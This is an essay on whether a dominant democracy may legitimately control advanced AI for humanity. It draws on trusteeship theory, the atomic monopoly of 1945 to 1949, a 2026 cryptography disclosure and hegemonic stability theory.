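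The most serious defense of taking control is that someone worse may take it if a democracy refuses. Mill used a version of this argument for the settler colonies, saying their tie to Britain kept them from being absorbed by a rival that might be "more despotic." If the danger is real and there is no time to arrange anything better, a democracy might not wrong foreigners by taking control without their agreement.

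But this would excuse only as much control as it took to keep the rival out, and only while sharing that control remained too dangerous. Keeping a hostile government from getting an AI system first doesn't require dictating Kenya's school curriculum or denying Kenyans a way to appeal. Even Mill wanted the settlers' tie to Britain to last only "so long as not disagreeable to the feelings of either party." He thought Britain should let them leave if they deliberately chose to, but he did not offer Indians the same choice.

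## Holding a technology in trust for humanity

John Stuart Mill described British rule in India as a moral trust, but Indians had no way to enforce its terms. Private law protects beneficiaries better. If an orphan's guardian spends her inheritance on himself, she can sue him and make him produce the accounts. A government that offers to hold AI in trust for humanity should likewise be able to say what it owes foreigners and how they could check whether it keeps its word. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti has given one of the fullest modern accounts of what states owe foreigners as trustees, which he uses to argue for restraints on powerful states.

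### What a trustee state owes foreigners

Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts. He thinks a state today is more like the owner of a small apartment in a crowded high-rise that nobody can leave. She still decides what happens in her apartment, but if her pipes leak, the water damages the apartment below. He concludes that governments are trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens.

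Benvenisti gives three moral grounds for this conclusion in *AJIL Symposium*, an online discussion of the article. The first is self-determination. A people is supposed to control its own future, but it can't if foreign governments shape its life without hearing from it. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than citizens needs a justification. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

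The first two grounds apply to AI fairly easily. The third fits less well, because American companies built their models rather than finding them in the ground. The companies did train them on text by people all over the world, but a separate argument would be needed to show that this gives those people a share in the models.

Benvenisti derives a few duties from these grounds. When a government makes policy, it must consider the interests of foreigners whom the policy may affect, give them a voice in the process, and explain its decision to them. It must also accommodate their interests when its own people lose nothing by it, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties apply to legislatures and courts as well as ministers, whether or not other states do the same.

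In his reply to the symposium's critics, Benvenisti illustrates the duty to give reasons with a dispute about whaling. A 1946 treaty lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research as it "thinks fit." Japan argued that no outside body could approve or disapprove its permits. Australia answered that Japan did not own the whales, so Japan had to show that the research was genuine and seriously consider the views of the International Whaling Commission. Benvenisti's theory supports Australia on this point, but the minimal duties it imposes leave the final decision with Japan. Other countries could shame Japan for a bad explanation but could not overrule its decision.

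The International Court of Justice went further in 2014, when it ruled that Japan's program was not scientific research in the treaty's sense and told Japan to revoke the permits. Five years later Japan left the Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A duty to give reasons can therefore expose a bad decision, but a state that dislikes the scrutiny may be able to escape it by withdrawing.

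By Benvenisti's standards, the US government handled its June 2026 order on foreign users badly. It gave no detailed reasons and listened to foreign governments only afterwards. A trustee could still have suspended the models, but it would have had to consider the effect on foreign hospitals, listen to their governments and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

### A limit on power and not a source of it

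Benvenisti describes these duties as "a limiting set of obligations rather than an enabling one." A driver's duty to look out for cyclists doesn't entitle her to tell them where to ride. In the same way, Washington's duty to consider Kenyans when it makes AI policy gives it no right to make AI policy for Kenya. The theory assumes that a state already has power over its own territory and companies, and describes how that state should treat the people its decisions affect.

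This makes trusteeship much less useful to a would-be steward than the word suggests. If the United States fulfilled all the duties Benvenisti describes, Kenyans would have fewer grounds for complaint, but they would not acquire a duty to obey American decisions or to refrain from building their own models. The theory also leaves the national mandate largely unchanged, since an elected government may still give priority to its own citizens if it can justify the degree of priority.

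The duties also would not end what republican political theorists call domination. Kenyans would get a hearing and an explanation, but they could not force the US government to change its decision.

### Doubts about the foundations

Critics in the 2013 symposium raised several objections to the theory. Jan Klabbers (2013), a professor of international law in Helsinki, admired it but thought the article too short for its ambitions. He said it didn't explain what to do about a state that consistently ignores everyone else, and it passed over evidence against its claim that international law is developing a duty to consult outsiders. In 2010, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, and found no duty to consult the affected local people in the agreements Argentina had cited. Benvenisti accepted that this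 judgment went against the trend he had described.

The human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden, in *AJIL Symposium*, found the moral foundations of Benvenisti's argument weak. Benvenisti cites philosophers who believe in equal moral worth but doesn't explain why people have it, which makes it hard to tell what duties follow from it. Many writers infer only that states must not violate foreigners' human rights, a much narrower duty than considering foreigners in every decision. McCrudden also saw no historical evidence that humanity ever authorized states to hold their territories on its behalf.

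McCrudden didn't think the duties were minimal either. In 2013 British politicians were debating whether to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, and their defiance of its court may have encouraged governments with worse records to defy it too. McCrudden asked whether members of Parliament, judges and even think-tank writers would have to weigh such distant effects. Benvenisti replied that they would, and that some already did. He pointed to India's Supreme Court, which had just rejected the drug company Novartis's claim to extended patent protection. The court thereby endorsed the Indian parliament's wish to keep medicines available to poor people outside India as well.

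McCrudden suggested that self-interest, past promises and common membership in a community could support similar duties with less controversy. They probably could support duties to America's allies. The United States has treaties with Britain, for example, and benefits when British hospitals are secure. But a duty that depends on self-interest or promises is weakest toward countries that have little to offer the United States and no promises from it. These are also the countries least able to protect themselves, so a theory of trusteeship for all humanity needs something like equal moral worth.

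### The colonial record

Trusteeship also has a bad history. *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (Fitzmaurice 2015) shows that Europeans used the central ideas of trusteeship to justify conquest. One of these ideas was human fellowship, the belief that all people belong to one community. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria inferred from this belief that travelers have a right to visit other peoples and trade with them.

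The English promoters of the Virginia Company used this right to justify war. William Strachey, the company's secretary in Virginia, wrote in 1612 that the native inhabitants had no right to refuse trade, because all human beings shared a "Common fellowship." If the inhabitants attacked, the colonists could defend themselves with force. Fitzmaurice argues from the company's minutes that it expected its growing colony to provoke such violence and may even have hoped for it. English settlers could therefore claim to be defending human fellowship while they took other people's land.

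In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) gives more examples to support the charge. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist who inspired Benvenisti, thought that the earth belonged to mankind in general and used this to defend European settlement on land whose inhabitants supposedly didn't need it. At Berlin in 1885, the European powers that set rules for dividing up Africa professed concern for the "moral and material well-being" of its peoples. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under foreign rule as a "sacred trust of civilization." Truman later used almost the same words about the atomic bomb.

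Benvenisti keeps the word anyway, partly because English judges had used the idea of a trust since about 1600 to restrain officials. He also thinks its bad history is useful. People need trustees when they can't check for themselves what someone is doing with their affairs, so they should begin from suspicion and make the trustee prove that he is serving them. "We should not trust our trustees," he writes. He considers "stewardship" a worse term because it sounds innocent and does not remind anyone of past abuses. (He has since softened on this. The legal philosopher David Luban reports that Benvenisti suggested "stewardship" to him as an alternative.)

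Luban (2018) offers a different defense in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*. A colonial trustee ruled people who had no state of their own, but in Benvenisti's theory every state is a trustee and keeps control of its own territory. Kenya owes consideration to Americans just as the United States owes it to Kenyans, so neither country is subject to the other.

Luban's defense works for domestic regulation, but not for decisive control. If the United States could stop every other country from building advanced AI, Kenya would be a trustee in name only, and its relationship with the United States would be much closer to the League's mandates. The modern theory excludes that kind of power, so a government that claims it can't use the theory to answer the charge of colonialism.

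### Duties that cost something

Benvenisti mostly limits accommodation to cases in which a state's own people lose nothing by it. Few cases involving AI meet that condition. Giving foreign companies access strengthens competitors, and if a government wants to stay ahead, almost any sharing reduces its lead. Unless a catastrophe was involved, a reluctant trustee could therefore refuse nearly every request and still claim to have done its duty.

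Luban argues for stronger duties, at least where peace is at risk. He points out that a government's own people are part of humanity too, and that their grandchildren will live with whatever dangers it neglects. He concludes that the government should accept short-term sacrifices to address threats that no country can manage alone. The argument is most persuasive for dangers that reach everyone, such as an AI-designed pathogen. It is weaker where foreigners would gain and Americans would only lose, as when a company abroad wants a better model to compete with an American one.

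Voters might refuse even sacrifices that would benefit their grandchildren. Luban answers that a majority has no democratic right to do whatever it wants, since it may not launch a war of aggression or massively violate human rights. He is right that a mandate has limits, but his examples are grave wrongs that international law already forbids, and he admits that a state's failure to act as a trustee for humanity is not yet illegal in itself.

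### The World Court's "trustees of humanity"

The phrase gained some official standing in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice described present generations as trustees of humanity, tasked with passing on decent living conditions to later ones. The UN General Assembly, at the urging of the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, had asked the court for an advisory opinion on what the law requires of states on climate change.

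In *Trustees of Humanity*, an essay posted in May, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory because the court rejected a purely domestic view of a state's responsibilities, treated sovereignty as part of a wider legal order and required states to consider others. He also thinks that trusteeship can settle when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question the judges left open.

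The opinion gives real but limited support. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and the court applied the phrase to generations, with people not yet born as the beneficiaries. Benvenisti's trustees are states, and most of the foreigners he has in mind are alive now. The two uses are still consistent on the question of power, because the court was explaining what states must do about harm they cause and gave no state a right to manage the climate for the others. A government that cited the opinion as grounds for taking charge of AI would be misreading it.

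### The atomic trust from 1945 to 1949

In August 1945, Truman declared the United States, Britain and Canada trustees of the atomic bomb. The American monopoly lasted four more years, long enough to compare the promise with what followed. In November 1945, he met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in Washington, and the three leaders offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same. They would withhold the industrial methods until there were enforceable safeguards against military use.

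Congress then shut out two of the three trustees, Britain and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, barred the government from sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that such safeguards existed. It also strictly controlled a broad class of secrets called "restricted data." It made no exception for the two allies, although British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos and Canada had supplied uranium. According to the act, atomic energy should promote public welfare and world peace, but always subject to the "paramount objective" of American defense and security.

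The act also went against wartime promises. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to keep collaborating after the war. Few members of Congress knew of these secret agreements. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it if it had seen the 1943 agreement. But Congress had a serious reason for caution, because it knew that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist. In January 1947, Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb, which it tested in 1952.

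While Congress was writing the act, the Truman administration was preparing an offer to give up the monopoly. A group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because a civilian nuclear plant and a weapons plant do much of the same work. They proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a nation would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

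Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages, after the system of control was working.

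Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's plan it would have to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreigners to its territory while only the United States had bombs. It also expected the new agency to have a pro-American majority, which could hold back Soviet industry and authorize punishment that the Soviet Union couldn't veto.

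These fears were reasonable, but so were the American ones. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from getting the bomb. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

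The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb several years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had helped by passing the design to the Soviets.

### How well the trustee behaved

The Baruch Plan deserves considerable credit on the duty to consider foreigners' interests. The United States offered to give up its most powerful weapon, which Benvenisti's minimal duties would not have required, on conditions that were demanding but not absurd. The offer also shows how holding something in trust differs from wanting to keep it. Truman had said that the trustees would hold the bomb until someone found a way to control it, and within a year his government proposed one.

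The United States has a weaker record of listening to other countries. Twelve countries had seats on the UN commission, so others had a forum, but Baruch treated his main terms as fixed and the United States kept building bombs during the talks. It set off two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after he presented the plan. Britain and Canada had no say in the law that excluded them.

The US government was unusually open at first, publishing a long account of the science and organization behind the bomb within days of Hiroshima. But it kept the size of its stockpile secret, so foreigners could not tell how strong the trustee was or whether it was preparing to use the bomb.

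From 1947 the United States sent radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories for medical research, which helped patients abroad and gave away little of military value. Sharing bomb designs with Britain was harder to judge. British scientists already knew much of what the act kept from them, but Fuchs had belonged to their team, so more sharing might well have led to more leaks.

As trustee, the United States behaved worst toward the people with the least power. Before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, an American officer asked the 167 inhabitants to leave their homes "for the good of mankind." In 1947 the United States also became the islanders' legal trustee, under a UN agreement that required it to protect them against the loss of their lands. By 1958 it had conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. After fallout from a 1954 test made people on other atolls ill, Marshall Islanders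 petitioned the UN to stop the explosions. The UN's Trusteeship Council let the tests continue and asked the United States to take precautions.

The islanders had safeguards that many people now want for AI, including a written trust, a supervising body and a right to petition that body, but nobody could make the trustee stop.

Even Truman's trust did not give other countries a duty not to build the bomb, and Britain did not wrong the United States by building one. The spread of nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous. That danger is a reason for everyone to accept common limits, but it does not show that the first country to build the bomb had a right to remain the only one.

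### Who hears first about a broken lock

Late in 2026 the US government again held a dangerous secret that affected people everywhere. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

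The weaknesses are mathematical, so a user in Nairobi is as exposed as one in Chicago. The companies say the threat is not immediate and does not affect the new US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum methods faster.

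Allies learned about the problem in different ways. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA."

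Germany's position was less clear. On November 30 its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining a rumor that an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). The Germans may not have been briefed, or they may have had to stay silent. The Financial Times later reported that the companies' findings do not break RSA-2048. By December 3 the BSI had followed the NSA in calling for stronger encryption, according to the Slovak news report *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026). A central bank with no classified channel to Washington might have known only what had been announced publicly.

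A good trustee would do much of the same. The companies had to tell someone first, and the NSA has the experts to check such a finding. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals attack the people a trustee should protect. Any country can adopt the remedy for free, and European researchers helped design it. Washington and the companies performed a trustee's most important duty when they announced that everyone should switch, and they gave up almost nothing by doing so.

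The delay between the discovery and the warning is questionable. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a way to break the code. If a foreign ministry used one of the weak algorithms during those months, some of its messages may be at risk even if it switches to a stronger one tomorrow. A short delay to check the finding and prepare advice would be easy to defend, but a long one that let American agencies secure their own systems first would need a much better explanation.

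The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reason both to warn other countries about weaknesses in their cryptography and to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses. But from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Given that history, other countries have good reason to want more than an assurance.

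Private law would handle such a conflict by making the trustee disclose it and show that he had not profited. The American government could do something similar without revealing how to break any system. It could give every country's cybersecurity agency the same advice at the same time on which kinds of system to replace first. It could withhold the advice from a government only if it had a specific reason to fear misuse, and state that reason. It could also help poorer countries replace their systems, which could otherwise take them years longer.

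If a trustee named the weak algorithms to nearly two hundred governments, one of them would probably leak the list. The trustee might therefore reasonably brief some countries before others, but it would then owe the others a fuller account once the danger had passed. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. After most other users have switched too, the US government could publish when it learned of the weaknesses, whom it told and when, and whether its spies had used them in the meantime.

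## Whether a dominant state that keeps order gains a right to lead

A trustee owes other countries duties but gets no right to govern them. Some defenders of American leadership argue instead from the world's need for order. They say only a hegemon, a state strong enough to set and enforce international rules, can keep order, so a state that does so has earned the right to lead. For about fifty years, scholars have tested the claim that order needs a hegemon, mostly on trade and money. The claim that keeping order earns a right to lead is a moral one, and it could be false even if order does need a hegemon.

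### Kindleberger on the 1930s

In May 1931 the largest bank in Austria failed. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* (Eichengreen and DeLong) describes how the panic spread from Vienna to Berlin and then to London and New York. German banks had money in Vienna, London banks had lent to Germans, and investors elsewhere feared that more banks would fail. A big enough lender might have stopped the panic. But according to *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988), the new Bank for International Settlements was too small, the Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more, and the United States and France had not yet accepted any responsibility beyond their own economies.

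Charles Kindleberger, an economist at MIT who had helped design the Marshall Plan, argued in 1973 that the world economy is unstable unless one country stabilizes it. That country has to buy goods nobody else will take, keep lending abroad during a slump, and lend to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914. He wrote that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." Instead, the US Congress raised tariffs in 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated.

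Kindleberger thought of leadership mainly as a burden. The leading country spends its own money on stability, and other countries benefit whether they contribute or not.

### A safeguard that costs 100

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose a safeguard against dangerous AI is a public good that costs 100 and is worth 250 to the world. A country that receives half of the benefit gains 125, so it will pay the whole cost and still come out 25 ahead. Everyone else gets the other 125 without paying.

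If the largest country receives only 30 percent of the benefit, it would gain 75 and spend 100. It won't pay, and the world goes without a safeguard worth two and a half times its cost. With these numbers, a country will pay alone only if it receives more than 40 percent of the benefit. This reasoning is the core of what political scientists call hegemonic stability theory.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory has to assume states can't act together. Two countries with 30 percent each would gain 75 apiece, so neither would pay the 100 alone. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead, and neither can leave it to the other. Cooperation is harder with three such countries, because any two could pay and each may hold out in the hope of being the third. They would need an agreement and some way to check that everyone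 kept it, but they would not need a hegemon. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even make countries better off as a group and spread the gains more fairly.

### Who pays for the order

A hegemon doesn't have to be as generous as Kindleberger's. In the account by Stokes (2018), in *Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin described one that keeps order out of self-interest and forces free riders to contribute. A hegemon could also charge other countries more than the order is worth to them. In the invented example, where the hegemon receives half of the benefit, the three cases might look like this:

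| Type of hegemon | Others pay | Hegemon's net gain | Others' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 25 | 125 |
| Coercive | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Exploitative | 140 | 165 | −15 |

The safeguard is equally good in every row, and the world as a whole gains 150. So showing that a hegemon keeps order doesn't show that it treats others well, or even that it leaves them better off.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) that a large, advanced economy gains income from open trade but depends on it less than its partners do. It would therefore lose less if trade stopped, and it can use that threat to get other things it wants. On this account, open trade gives a hegemon both a reason to lead and power over its followers.

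Stokes thinks the United States has mostly been between benign and coercive. It recovers more than it spends, often without threatening anyone, because the world uses its dollars and many countries rely on its army. Other countries accept this as long as replacing the system would leave them worse off than keeping it. That gives them a reason to stay, but they would have the same reason to tolerate a bad leader if they had no better alternative.

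### What the tests found

Krasner tested the theory on six periods between 1820 and the mid-1970s, measuring trade openness by tariffs, trade's share of national income and the amount of trade within regional blocs. The theory explained three of the periods. Trade opened as Britain rose, closed a little as Britain declined after 1880, and opened again under the United States after 1945.

It did worse on the other three periods. Trade grew just before the First World War, although Britain was still declining. Between the wars, the United States already had the strongest economy, yet it raised tariffs. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the American lead shrank without a clear turn toward protectionism.

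The interwar failure is weaker evidence against Kindleberger's version, because he thought a leader must be willing as well as able. But that requirement makes his version harder to refute, since one can blame any breakdown on an unwilling hegemon. It also weakens the political case for dominance, because making one state very strong doesn't guarantee order if that state may decline to lead, as the United States did in 1930.

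In the 1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner predicted that American decline would bring instability and closed markets. Webb and Krasner (1989) checked this prediction in *Hegemonic stability theory*. The American share of the output of the rich countries in the OECD had fallen from 58% in 1953 to 39% in 1975, but world trade kept growing faster than output and the international economic system did not collapse. This was only a partial test, because the American share stopped falling in the 1970s and the United States remained by far the largest economy.

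The evidence on monetary systems was also mixed. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) compared the gold standard before 1914, the unstable system between the wars, and Bretton Woods, the system of fixed exchange rates that the Allies designed in 1944. He found some support for the theory, but he also found that the stable periods had depended heavily on negotiation and cooperation. In the Baring crisis of 1890, for example, the Bank of England, which was supposed to stabilize the system, had to borrow gold from France and Russia.

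Eichengreen's model suggests that a dominant state may also be bad at enforcing the rules. A small country that devalues its currency can gain a lot of exports for its size, while a huge country that retaliates may hurt itself more than the offender. He also found that a dominant state's efforts to stabilize the monetary system tend to weaken its ability to keep doing so. Under Bretton Woods, the United States supplied the dollars the world needed until foreigners held more dollars than its gold could cover. In 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

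The newest test, *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable. Using 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020, it finds that dominant states spur treaty-making and that trade between two countries tends to grow after they sign a treaty. In *How superpowers shape trade*, a podcast about the research, Phillips and Martin (2025) add that treaty-signing has dropped over the past 15 years as sharply as it did during the world wars.

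This is good evidence that hegemons help to organize cooperation, but the 77,000 treaties come from a period with only two clear hegemons, Britain and the United States. We also can't tell much from a count of treaties about how willingly the weaker side signed. Krasner thought British power had opened much of the world to trade, and he included India among the places Britain had forced open.

### Cooperation after the hegemon

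Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, offers an explanation for why the collapse did not come. He accepts that American power did a lot to create the postwar economic institutions, but argues that such arrangements are easier to maintain than to create. Once governments have shared rules, a place to meet and a record of who kept their promises, they lose something by letting these lapse, so they may keep cooperating under conditions in which they could never have started. Keohane (2016) returned to the argument in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*.

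The G7 looks like a real case of Snidal's small group. Rich democracies created it in the mid-1970s, when the United States could no longer sustain Bretton Woods alone. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* calls it a "group hegemon" that replaced American predominance with collective leadership. But by 1988 Kindleberger thought its summits produced little more than photographs. He didn't expect the International Monetary Fund to fill the gap in a crisis either, because it decided slowly and a lender may have only hours to act.

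Keohane's argument is less reassuring for AI than for trade because it depends on institutions that already exist. The United States built the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in the 1940s. The UN's global dialogue on AI has only just begun, and the White House opposes global governance of AI. If American leadership in AI ended now, other countries would have very few institutions to maintain.

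### What a leader in AI could supply

Security against misuse is the service that best fits the theory. If safeguards stop everyone from using AI to design a pathogen, Kenyans are safer whether or not Kenya paid for the safeguards, and nobody can exclude them from the benefit.

But the example with the number 100 assumes that one country can secure the benefit by paying for it alone. Even if American companies guard their models perfectly, someone could still make the pathogen if a company elsewhere releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Moonshot's July model showed how quickly a foreign company can nearly match American models. An American hegemon could pay for its own safeguards, but it would also have to persuade or force others to adopt theirs.

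Smallpox posed a similar problem, because the virus could return from any country that still had it. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's campaign against it during the Cold War, and the Soviets donated huge amounts of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. No hegemon had ordered the campaign, though it helped that nobody had anything to gain from keeping smallpox, whereas countries do stand to gain from keeping powerful AI.

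Testing is a public good only if the government doing it chooses to share the results. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can tell a hundred countries with no more effort than one, but it can also keep the finding to itself. It can withhold access to the models even more easily, as the June 2026 order showed.

Krasner (1990), in *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy*, drew a similar distinction between trade and money. Only members got the benefits of the GATT agreements, so it is hard to see trade as a public good. It is harder to exclude countries from the benefits of monetary stability, and even the Soviet Union, which was outside the GATT, benefited somewhat from the dollar-based financial system. Access to AI is more like trade under the GATT, because a country that supplies it can charge for it or attach conditions. That country doesn't have to support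 free riders, so it can't claim much credit for doing so.

The example also gives reason to doubt that AI needs a hegemon. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output, so by either measure its share of the benefit would probably fall short of the 40 percent that would make paying alone worthwhile. But if the safeguard prevented a catastrophe and was worth 2,500 instead of 250, any country with more than 4 percent of the benefit would gain by paying the full 100, and several countries would qualify. A hegemon is most useful when a safeguard is expensive compared with the harm it prevents, and safeguards against catastrophic risks mostly cost little compared with that harm.

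A defender of dominance can answer that safety mainly requires time. A laboratory that spends six months testing a model may lose its lead to one that doesn't. A country that is far ahead can accept the delay, while two evenly matched rivals may both feel they have to skip the tests. This argument is good, and it applies to AI better than Kindleberger's does. A big lead makes caution easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a country will be cautious.

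Krasner's picture of the United States after 1945 supports both sides. Its dominance freed it from constraints that other states faced and let it pursue very ambitious aims. It used that freedom to rebuild Western Europe and Japan, but it also fought in Vietnam, where he says it had no important economic interests, and secretly helped overthrow governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile.

### From supplying order to a right to lead

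Being ahead in AI doesn't make a country a leader that others have to respect. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, illustrate this with two Olympic champions. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world, but the other sprinters didn't regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe also won gold medals, but he became a leader only later, when he ran the sport's governing body. Similarly, a country that buys American chips or copies an American model has not agreed to follow American rules. China, too, has to win followers for the AI rules it wants to write.

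In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake describes authority between states as a bargain. The dominant state provides order, and weaker states accept some of its commands because they value the order more than the freedom they give up. He found that countries more subordinate to the United States tended to spend less on their own defense and were more likely to join its wars. To keep the bargain, the dominant state must also convince weaker states that it won't abuse its power.

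G. John Ikenberry, another political scientist, explains how it might convince them. In *After Victory* (2001) he argues that a state that has just won a great war can make its advantage last by restraining itself through institutions that limit what it may do and give weaker states a voice. Those states then have less reason to fear it or unite against it. His main American examples are NATO and the postwar economic institutions. Stokes describes the risk of too little restraint. If a hegemon pushes allied governments too hard, their voters may punish those governments for going along.

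As a defense of American control of AI, the argument would run:

1. The United States supplies an order that other countries need.
2. Those countries gain more from the order than they give up for it.
3. A state that supplies such an order has a right to others' compliance with the rules that sustain it.
4. So the United States has a right to others' compliance with its rules on AI.

The first two premises are empirical, and the evidence above suggests that they hold in some places and periods. The third is moral, and Lake and Ikenberry don't establish it, because they mostly explain why weaker states go along. That is legitimacy in the sociological sense, which depends on what people believe. Also, the bargain is usually made by governments rather than their citizens. In 1905 the United States took over the customs houses of the Dominican Republic, one of the countries Lake discusses, and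 used the money to pay its foreign creditors. The Dominican president had agreed, with American warships nearby, but his agreement doesn't settle whether Dominicans then had a duty to respect the arrangement.

The best argument for the third premise is that fairness requires you to do your share when you enjoy something others work to provide. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against this idea in 1974. He imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to run it, with music, news and amusing stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window for months, and now your turn has come. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up the day, because you never asked for the broadcasts and could hardly avoid hearing them. If people could create duties that way, anyone could obligate you by doing you a favor you had no chance to refuse.

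Decisive control of AI would let a state provide many benefits that people in other countries could not decline. If American safeguards prevented a pandemic, for example, Kenyans would benefit whether or not they wanted to, so receiving the benefit couldn't show that they accepted American rule.

But people don't need music to survive. The philosopher George Klosko argues that people can owe a fair share toward goods that everyone needs, such as defense against attack, even if they never chose them. This is plausible for protection from an engineered pathogen, because it would be wrong for a country to enjoy that protection while letting its own laboratories sell pathogen designs.

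Even so, fairness supports much less than a right to lead. Klosko requires the burdens as well as the benefits to be fairly shared, which rules out exploitative hegemons and probably some coercive ones. Under his principle, people owe a contribution to a common effort. A state that keeps order may therefore ask others to help, but that doesn't entitle it to make their decisions for them. If Kenya adopts good safeguards of its own design, it has done its share, even if Washington would have preferred different ones.

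Goods that the leader can withhold are different, because people can also turn them down. A hospital in Nairobi that signs up for an American model on published terms has accepted those terms, as has a government that joins a testing program by treaty. This gives the supplier a claim, but only against those who signed and only for what they agreed to. The claim is weak when there is no other supplier, because the hospital then has no more choice than David Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

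The argument therefore has a problem with both kinds of benefit. The benefits that best show a need for a leader are ones that nobody can refuse, and those don't create a duty to obey. People can accept or refuse access to a model, but an ordinary supplier could sell that access on agreed terms, so it doesn't require a hegemon.

### When the leader stops

If supplying order did earn a state the right to lead, the state would lose that right when it stopped supplying order. Several writers think the United States has reached that point. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, dates American hegemony from 1945 to 2020 and argues that Donald Trump is now throwing it away by attacking allies, cutting research and breaking promises. He calls hegemony a practice that a country must keep renewing. He predicts a balance of power rather than Chinese hegemony, because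 China's leaders seem no keener to lead than Americans were in 1920.

Stokes takes a calmer view than DeLong, who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury and is openly contemptuous of Trump. In 2018 Stokes expected American elites to return to the old role after Trump's first term, because the United States still profited from it. Voters elected Trump again in 2024, which suggests that a country can give up a profitable position if enough of its people think they are paying for everyone else. Stokes had warned that globalization left many Americans feeling that way.

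In AI the withdrawal is only partial. American companies still serve users around the world, and the December warning about weak cryptography was public. But other countries can't count on such services continuing. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, lost access to new models for a time. Under a theory that bases the right to lead on stability, unpredictable supply weakens a state's claim almost as much as no supply.

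Unreliable leadership does further harm because followers give things up when they rely on a leader. The states Lake describes as subordinate spent less on their armies while the United States protected them. If a leader encourages other countries to rely on its AI models and then cuts them off, they may be worse off than if it had never led. They are still free to make other plans. European governments are founding their own frontier laboratory, and nobody could reasonably call that disloyal.

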